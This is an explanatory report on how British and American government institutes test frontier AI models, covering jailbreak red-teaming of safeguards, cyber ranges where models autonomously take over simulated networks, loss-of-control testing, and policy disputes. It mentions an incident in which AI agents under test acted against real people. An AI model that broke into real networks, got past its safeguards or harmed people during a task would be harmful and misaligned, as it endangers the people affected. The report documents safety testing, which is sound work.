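# What governments can learn about frontier AI capability from their own testing programmes

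## How governments test frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models test them before release and publish some of their findings, and governments have also tested them since November 2023. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry, does this testing. In the United States, government testing began at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the intelligence and cyber agencies took on a larger share from mid-2026. Government testers mostly want to know how much a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, how easily a user can get round the developer's built-in limits, and whether a model could evade human control.

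When officials rely on a developer's own reports, they rely on a company with a product to sell to choose the tests, run them and decide which results to publish. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

Governments have reasons besides independence to run their own tests. They hold secret information about how attackers work and what weapons programmes need, and companies cannot design tests around information they are not allowed to see. Governments can also give the same tasks to rival firms' models, including foreign models whose makers do not have to report to them. NIST lists CAISI assessments in 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters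 and run them. Officials also need evidence for their own decisions, such as which public networks to harden first, and a company testing its product has little reason to gather it.

### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing, describes a simple evaluation that uses a private set of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions. Human experts, most with doctorates, scored 48% on these questions and 38% on a matching set in biology. By 2025 the best models beat the experts' biology score by up to 60%.

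*Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit what users can get from a model, for example by refusing to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. In *red-teaming*, the tester plays the attacker or directs a model to do so. An AISI specialist might spend hours looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model past its refusals. AISI found a weakness in the safeguards of every system it tested up to late 2025, but the effort required varied. Two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards for some kinds of malicious request.

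Two kinds of cyber test are very common. A *capture-the-flag task* is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string. For example, a model might have to exploit a faulty login page on a small website to reach a string in a file that only an administrator can open. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which people or models can try attacks and defences without touching real systems. A model might start with one office worker's account and have to cross several machines to reach a protected database. Specialists disagree about how well success on a range predicts success against a real, defended network.

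*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools and computing budget. Much of this work is building a scaffold, the software that lets a model run code, use a browser or break a job into parts. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering problems, by almost 40% over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold.

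The *token budget* is the cap on how much text a model may read and write in one test run, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with a budget of one million tokens may run out halfway through an attack that it would have finished with ten million. In early 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that models succeeded more often on cyber tasks when given larger budgets. AISI later reported that raising the cap also changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. A test score therefore measures what a model can do within a given budget. AISI acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

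Testers often summarise results as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. On AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon at a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the horizon was doubling every few months and that the pace was increasing.

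### One test from start to finish

Suppose that a developer plans to release a new model in a few weeks and a government institute wants to measure its hacking ability.

The institute first needs *pre-deployment access*, meaning access for testers before the public release, and it gets this by agreement. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and CAISI's arrangements are voluntary too. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, kept access voluntary. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model to other trusted partners, on terms that cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation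 and Security*, 2026). The order rules out reading the section on access as authority for a mandatory licence. The reliability of voluntary access is disputed. In autumn 2026, British testers lost early access for 17 days after a White House request to developers.

Next the developer supplies a version of the model, which may differ from the one the public will use. According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. This is because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on the hacking task, and that score reflects its refusal training rather than its hacking ability. To test the safeguards themselves, a tester needs the product with every filter switched on. The developer may also still be changing an early version when it is tested. In November 2025 AISI published alignment tests that covered a "pre-release snapshot"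 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Results from a snapshot apply to the released product only to the extent that the two are alike.

The testers then choose or write tasks. To test the new model's hacking ability, they would probably begin with capture-the-flag tasks, which are cheap to run and easy to mark, and then move to a range, which costs more but is closer to a real operation. AISI grades its cyber tasks in four levels, from novice to expert. An apprentice-level task suits someone with less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task suits someone with more than ten years. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025 they completed half, and one model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI's cyber time horizons rely on experts' estimates of how long tasks take humans, not on measured times, so any error in the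 estimates carries over to the horizons.

In biology, AISI sets models long written tasks, such as writing a full laboratory protocol. It also runs *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do with a model than without one. In one study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Uplift studies are slow and need volunteers, but testing a model on its own cannot show how much it helps people.

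Once the tasks are ready, the testers load them into an evaluation program. AISI wrote one called Inspect and made it open-source in April 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it. The model works inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with the tools the testers allow.

Testers then repeat each task, because a model can solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. In its trends report, AISI usually ran each model ten times on each task. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate on a single task. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 16 percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 25% will fail all ten runs about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056) and appear incapable of the task. An average over dozens of tasks is much steadier, because chance errors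 on separate tasks partly cancel. More runs would improve the estimates for the hard individual tasks that matter most to security officials, but long agent runs are expensive. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that continues runs where uncertainty is high and stops them where the estimate has settled.

Scoring a capture-the-flag task takes no judgement because the model either finds the correct string or does not. Written work is harder to score. AISI uses two language models to grade biology protocols from 1 to 10, where a score under 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. To check whether the scores were meaningful, AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Testers also read transcripts, because a model can pass a task by taking a shortcut that the task's author did not intend.

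Testers share their findings with the developer, who may still have time to act on them. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of CAISI's agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, but their source is the annual report of AISI's parent ministry, so the figure is the government's own.

Officials also receive the results. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the US government who give feedback on evaluations and may take part in them. AISI describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific grasp of the dangers of advanced AI.

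Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. AISI regularly posts results for named models but withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, but NIST lists only a handful of assessments of named models. Some testing is classified from the start. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

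### From two safety institutes to a "super intelligence" centre

The British and US programmes both date from November 2023. Britain set up what was then the AI Safety Institute in the same month as its AI summit at Bletchley Park. NIST established a US AI Safety Institute after a directive from President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The British institute had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May.

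In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access and research, and exchange staff. That August the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Newer systems have long since overtaken both models, but the tests matter as a precedent because two governments examined the same commercial product before its release and then published their findings.

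Both governments renamed their testing institutes in 2025 for political reasons. President Trump repealed Biden's AI order within hours of taking office in January. According to Broadband Breakfast, the repeal also ended a framework that had required companies to share safety data with the federal government. In February the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI. According to NIST (2025), the centre stayed inside the agency and became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Testing continued in both countries. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. That total is not directly comparable with CAISI's 40 evaluations, since one system can go through several evaluations.

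On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers it had agreements with to five. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May.

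Four weeks later, Executive Order 14409 moved the centre of American testing towards the security agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. Another order, in September, required all federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI changed its name accordingly that autumn, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new one. Most of its published assessments carry the old name.

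### Who does what

More agencies are involved on the American side. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide for specialists considering government work, describes the agencies' roles after the order. The table lists these roles alongside those of the British and international bodies.

| Body | Place in government | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK science ministry | Tests models before and after release; builds evaluation tools |
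| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of GCHQ, the UK signals-intelligence agency | Advises organisations on cyber defence; works with AISI on safeguards and defensive uses of AI |
| CAISI | NIST, US Commerce Department | Holds voluntary agreements with developers; leads unclassified evaluations |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of War | Helps build a classified cyber benchmark; decides which models count as "covered" |
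| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Helps build the benchmark; directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies |
| US Treasury | Finance ministry | Helps build the benchmark; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| National laboratories | US Department of Energy | Offer classified facilities, supercomputers and weapons expertise |
| Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) | National bodies in many countries | Coordinate the response to cyber incidents |
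| International network of institutes | Members from several governments | Compares methods and runs joint tests |

A "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber ability passes a threshold that the agencies set with the classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. NIST has tested models for more than two years but has only a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the access scheme. Horizon reports surprise that NIST's role is so small, and notes that OpenAI and others in industry wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluating. The NSA has a large staff of cyber specialists and an AI Security Center that already works with CAISI on evaluations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that by August the agency had a key role in the voluntary testing programme and that its deputy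 director wanted access to "all" models. The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had finalised the programme's rules in August without releasing them. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the rules covered.

CAISI still has a broad formal remit. NIST tasks it with assessing cyber, biological and chemical risks, checking foreign systems for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign influence, and tracking how American and rival models compare. CAISI can draw on the energy department's 17 laboratories, three of which (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design or support nuclear weapons and have deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The June order did not assign the department any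 testing, but Horizon considers the laboratories a plausible place for evaluation work if CAISI's role shrinks. CISA has a long list of duties, but it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

Britain divides the work more simply. AISI examines the models, and the NCSC knows the networks that attackers would target. They have worked together on how defenders can use frontier models and on how outsiders should report flaws in AI safeguards, drawing on the way security researchers report software bugs.

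CERTs learn about AI from actual break-ins and from rehearsals such as the *tabletop exercise*, in which officials and companies talk through a scripted incident. If a hospital's systems fail in the script, for example, each participant has to explain whom they would call and what they would shut down.

The institutes also meet as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first convened in San Francisco in November 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that have set up comparable organisations, including France and Japan. In a joint exercise that AISI wrote up in July 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. At their meeting in Seoul a year later, they were still working out common practice for evaluations. Smaller partnerships run alongside the network. In July 2026,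 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found them weaker than those of the leading closed American models.

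## Four views of what state testing is worth

Officials, company executives and outside critics disagree about what governments gain from testing. The ministers and scientists behind AISI think a public institute should gather evidence for the government and publish as much as it safely can. The White House treats the tests as security work and has wanted American agencies to go first. Others want laws that require companies to hand over their models, because companies can leave voluntary arrangements. Some security specialists give reasons to doubt that controlled tests predict real harm well. If they are right, defence work and actual incidents would be better sources of evidence. Few people hold only one of these positions, and the British government has at some point held parts of all four.

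### A public institute with its own evidence

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute so that sudden progress in AI would be less likely to catch the country, or the rest of the world, off guard. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that ministers could find out little about the most advanced models for themselves. Most tests took place inside the companies that built the models, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers thought they needed to understand the technology better to write good policy, so they wanted tests "independent of commercial pressures", run by people who answer to the public.

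They also thought a government body could act as a go-between for rival companies, besides running tests that draw on secret knowledge. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what those companies tell each other. If testers find a prompt that strips the safeguards from one company's model, they can try it on competitors' models and warn whoever is affected, without naming the company whose model failed first.

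The founders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately did not make it a regulator. They gave it no responsibility for release decisions and ruled out certifying any model as "safe". AISI has kept to this. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it says it does not want to mandate requirements, but to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. This appeals to companies, who have less to fear from a scientific body than from one that can ban their products. But AISI also acknowledged that month that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, which means a test shortly before release comes too late for those risks.

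Supporters of a public institute value publication highly. When AISI published its trends report in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the institute for building "scientific capability inside government to understand these systems as they evolve". Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, called the report the most robust public evidence yet from a government body (both in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, officials use the findings in policy decisions and in daily dealings with companies, national security partners and other governments. The factsheet also presents the work as "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. It is reasonable for a ministry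 to want such proof, but wanting it gives the ministry a stake in the institute looking successful.

AISI has limited what it publishes from the start. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade body, told its members that AISI would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. This means outsiders have to take some of the institute's conclusions on trust, which was the original complaint about the companies.

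People who dislike regulation can hold this view too. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter essay written before the American institute became CAISI, argued for keeping the institute, increasing its funding and leaving it "nonregulatory". The essay said that the federal government needed a robust ability to measure what determined attackers could do with frontier models, and that closing the body that already did this would only mean having to build another.

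### Testing as security work

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an unnamed senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was "Because they're American companies", and the second was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

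The second reason can support a serious argument, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can find them in the programs that banks, hospitals and armies run. Until someone fixes those flaws, anyone with access to the model can use them to break in. Suppose an unreleased model finds a flaw in a file-transfer program used by forty federal agencies. If the agencies learn of it on Monday and patch it by Friday, releasing the model the following week does them little damage. But if another government's testers find the flaw at the same time, the details could leak, or that government's spies could keep them for later use. An American official might also point out that AISI works closely with the NCSC, which is part of a signals-intelligence agency.

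Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, recounts that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. If so, an agency that already knows how foreign hackers work has a large advantage over a civilian body that would have to learn.

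Supporters of Britain's AI Security Institute accept that some tests need secret knowledge. The institute has said so too, and so has CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The dispute is over who should run those tests, who should see the results, and whether allies have to wait.

The argument for making allies wait is the weakest part of the White House's case. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so making AISI wait also delays protecting them. An ally could test at the same time under the same secrecy rules. The official told Politico that the policy "with every new frontier model" had been for America to review it first. That is hard to reconcile with the joint tests of 2024, though those took place under a different president. The White House dropped the request in October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI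 security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain.

### Legal powers to test

Anyone who wants testers to have legal powers can cite that dispute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it showed that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. They note that changing this would require legislation, but they do not ask for a law. They propose that AISI depend less on early access by helping British testing companies grow and by acting as an "honest broker" that belongs to neither AI superpower.

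Part of the case for compulsory testing is that voluntary testing gives a biased sample. A tester who needs consent sees only the models that companies choose to show, at a time and on terms they accept. A company with an alarming model has the most reason to decline. If only the seven most careful of ten developers volunteered, ministers would get too favourable a picture of the industry even if every test were excellent, because the three models they most needed to know about would be missing.

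Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that disclosure rules were no longer enough. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with technical tests and the power to block or reverse a release. In September he conceded that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report need not be complete.

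Amodei (2026) made his fullest proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for a law. Stanton (2026) summarises them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access". The other two principles would limit how far AI can speed up its own development and how fast the whole industry advances.

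The government could block internal training and use as well as public releases. This would cover the risks that AISI says now appear during development, but it would go well beyond what AISI or CAISI can do today. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which differs from leaving them to the security agencies.

His main reason for compulsion is that even if most companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. He still thinks setting an example matters a lot, and describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices because recruits and customers reward those practices. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, and the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies in September encouraged similar steps.

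Under Amodei's plan, though, the state might do little testing itself. If licensed private organisations do most of the work, officials will learn about capability from those organisations' reports, and may never build the technical staff that AISI's founders wanted. Developers could also look for lenient testers, as companies can look for lenient auditors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal to address this, under which each developer would hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators.

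National laws also have limits. CEPA warns that companies could face overlapping and competing test regimes. Britain can make testing a condition of selling a model there, but it has much less power over an American company that has not released anything yet. If Britain required early access and the United States forbade it, the company would have to break one government's rules. Legal powers would therefore be most useful to the United States, where the developers are, and which the White House wants to put first.

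The British government seems to want some binding rules. According to Butcher, who cites The Telegraph, it was preparing in October to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. The next day, AISI published its statement that it was not seeking to mandate anything. The two positions are compatible, since ministers can seek rules that their technical institute does not enforce, but companies may find it hard to rely on that distinction.

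### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI "czar" and now an adviser on science and technology, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported his criticism in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day.

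The economic argument behind the charge is that much of the cost of a test regime is the same for every company. If tests, evaluators and paperwork cost $30 million for each model, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $60 million in the bank would have to spend half of it. The government would thus leave the largest companies with fewer competitors. Open-weight developers could fare even worse, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious regulator might refuse to approve its release at all.

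Sacks had been suspicious of Anthropic's motives for months. In July he attacked efforts to label Chinese open-weight models as the products of intellectual property theft. He said this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". His examples were Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American companies that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was discussing open models rather than government testing, but his examples show which companies he thinks strict rules would hurt.

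In September he asked the large companies a more awkward question: if they think AI is moving too fast, why don't they just slow down? *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarises his position as "they do not need Washington's permission". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. A company whose product caused harm would pay for it afterwards. No official would decide in advance which models could go on sale, so large companies would have no approval process to bend in their favour.

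Amodei published his plan before Sacks attacked it, but the essay answers the September question. If one company slows down, that does not stop a competitor from carrying on. Anthropic had also accepted some delay on its own, moving the training of its next model from November to January. It now also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to go first, but this is fairly weak evidence of good faith because a market leader can withstand a two-month delay more easily than anyone else. The system for assigning evaluators is a better reply, since the company would no longer choose its own examiner.

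Some critics who want strict regulation share part of Sacks's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race with no limits is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he objects to letting Amodei set the terms when Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI risk and thinks the industry's safety efforts are inadequate, found a draft bill leaked from Anthropic stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

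These are good reasons to keep companies from writing the rules, but much weaker reasons to keep testing voluntary, because voluntary testers can be captured too. An institute that needs a company's consent for its next test has reason to avoid embarrassing that company over the last one. Legal powers would remove that pressure, but they would also make the institute more worth capturing, since a company could then use it to block a rival's product. Liability also has gaps, because it works only when a victim can trace the harm to a particular model and the company can afford to pay, and neither is certain after a large cyberattack or an epidemic.

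### Learning from defence and incidents

A model that can break into a simulated network does real damage only if someone uses it against a real target and the defenders fail to stop it. The number of successful attacks is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed against real, defended systems. Tests on a simulated network, or cyber range, give some information about that share but none about the number of attempts. Test scores can therefore rise while damage stays flat, if few criminals use the new models or if defenders fix their systems quickly enough.

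Something like this may have happened in 2026. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes warning, but Martin reported in late September that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. The reason is unclear. The tests may have overstated the danger. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, or better at hiding their attacks. Or the warnings may have worked, in which case the tests helped prevent the harm they pointed to.

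Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, describes what attack tests leave out. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as a working exploit or malware that reports back to its owner, and automated systems handle such signals well. Martin quotes Chismon as saying that defence "doesn't always have a clear success state". Defenders also work on live systems. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can take down a company's remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it.

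Chismon was explaining why attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. He did not dismiss tests of models, but his argument implies a limit to what the institutes can learn from them. The features that make attack easy to automate also make it easy to test. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, finding the hidden string shows that the attack worked. An institute that concentrates on tasks it can mark cleanly will learn a lot about attack and much less about whether defenders can keep up. To find that out, someone has to use AI on real networks and see what breaks. The NCSC is developing a system called Cyber Shield for this kind of defensive work, and it has published a framework for judging which steps to automate. Under the framework, defenders consider how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the result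 would be.

AISI's founders warned in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities and would not be enough to ensure safety. They planned to study some harms after release through usage data and incident reports. They cited cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety as fields with established ways of sharing such information.

Field evidence arrives only after the damage is done. Governments can learn from cyber incidents because they are common and most do limited harm. AI-assisted epidemics would do too much harm for governments to wait for them to show whether the biology tests were right. So field evidence should carry more weight in cyber policy than in biological security, where controlled tests may be all that officials have. Narayan's case for testing models as they evolve, and "not after the fact", is strongest for dangers that have not yet produced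 any incidents.

### Where the views part

The four views lead to different policies mainly because their holders would answer seven questions differently:

- How realistic are the tests? If success on a cyber range says little about a defended network, the White House has less reason to hurry and governments have more reason to study incidents.
- How large are the measurement errors? A regulator that can block a model needs more reliable results than an institute that only gives advice.
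- What do state testers learn that developers would not have told them? If the answer is very little, a public institute is an expensive way to repeat the companies' work. If companies hold back important facts, the case for legal powers improves.
- How much can exercises, defensive trials and incident reports add, and do they arrive early enough for officials to act?
- Who should see the results? Publication lets outsiders check the government's work, but details of a dangerous ability may help attackers.
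- Is the testing itself safe? AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people, an incident that it reported in August. It resumed most of its testing only around the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
- Do the findings change what governments do? AISI's supporters expect good evidence to persuade ministers and companies. Amodei and others who want binding rules doubt that persuasion is enough when a company stands to lose money.

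## Do attack simulations show what a model could do to a real network?

An attack simulation is useful to ministers only if its results apply to the networks of real hospitals, banks and companies. AISI has made its tests more realistic in stages since 2023. By November 2026 a model could take over a well-secured simulated company without human help. But AISI had not yet published a test in which a security team tried to stop the attack, so its results apply best to organisations without such a team.

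### From questions to whole networks

AISI began by asking models questions in chat. Their answers showed what they knew about hacking, but a model that can explain how to exploit a faulty login page may still fail to write code that does it.

Capture-the-flag tasks, which came next, test whether a model can apply knowledge in practice. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 tasks covering skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code).

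No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a comparison AISI ran soon after, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. All four percentages are consistent with 105 runs per model, such as five runs on each of 21 tasks. If each model had 105 runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72, a difference too small to rank the two.

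A real attack on a company is a chain of such tasks. The attacker has to explore the network, take over one machine, find a way from it to the next, and keep track of what has worked over hours or days. A high score on separate puzzles doesn't show that a model can do this. If a model had a 73% chance of success at each of 32 steps and couldn't retry any of them, it would complete the chain about once in 24,000 attempts (0.73³² ≈ 0.00004). Models can retry failed steps, and many steps are easier than an expert puzzle, so their odds are far better than that. But nobody could work out those odds from the puzzle scores, so AISI had to test whole attacks.

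The puzzles were also becoming too easy. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* describes a reverse-engineering puzzle, rated at 12 hours of expert work, that GPT-5.5 solved in roughly ten minutes. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks in the suite on every run. A test that the best models always pass cannot show which of them is better, or how much better the next one is.

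### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI and SpecterOps, an American security company, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a small company's network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether a model could break in from outside.

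Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) notes that no model had completed this range before Mythos Preview, which did so in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 followed at the end of April with two in ten. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

AISI also counts how many steps a model completes, so it can compare models that never finish the simulation. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If AISI had counted only full successes, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that completed no steps.

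AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, and so did GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, before it reached the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The warning was sensible, because the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts weeks later.

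### What ten runs can show

With only ten runs, the true success rate could be far from the one AISI measured. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals (Clopper–Pearson) for the results above.

| Range | Model | Report | Full successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
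| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, any true success rate between about 7% and about 65% is plausible. With a true rate of about 7%, it would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and with a rate of about 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer equally rarely. Rates outside this interval fit the result badly.

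The intervals overlap too much to rank the models from the table alone. Even the rise from three successes to six between the two Mythos checkpoints could be luck. If both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a split of six to three, or a more uneven one, would happen about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

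A defender should use these results to estimate the chance of at least one success, because an attacker who can try again needs only one. If each try has a 30% chance of success, ten independent tries have about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Even if the true rate is about 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is roughly 50%. A model that fails most of the time can therefore still be dangerous if its runs are cheap and nobody reacts to the failures.

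### Zero Energy

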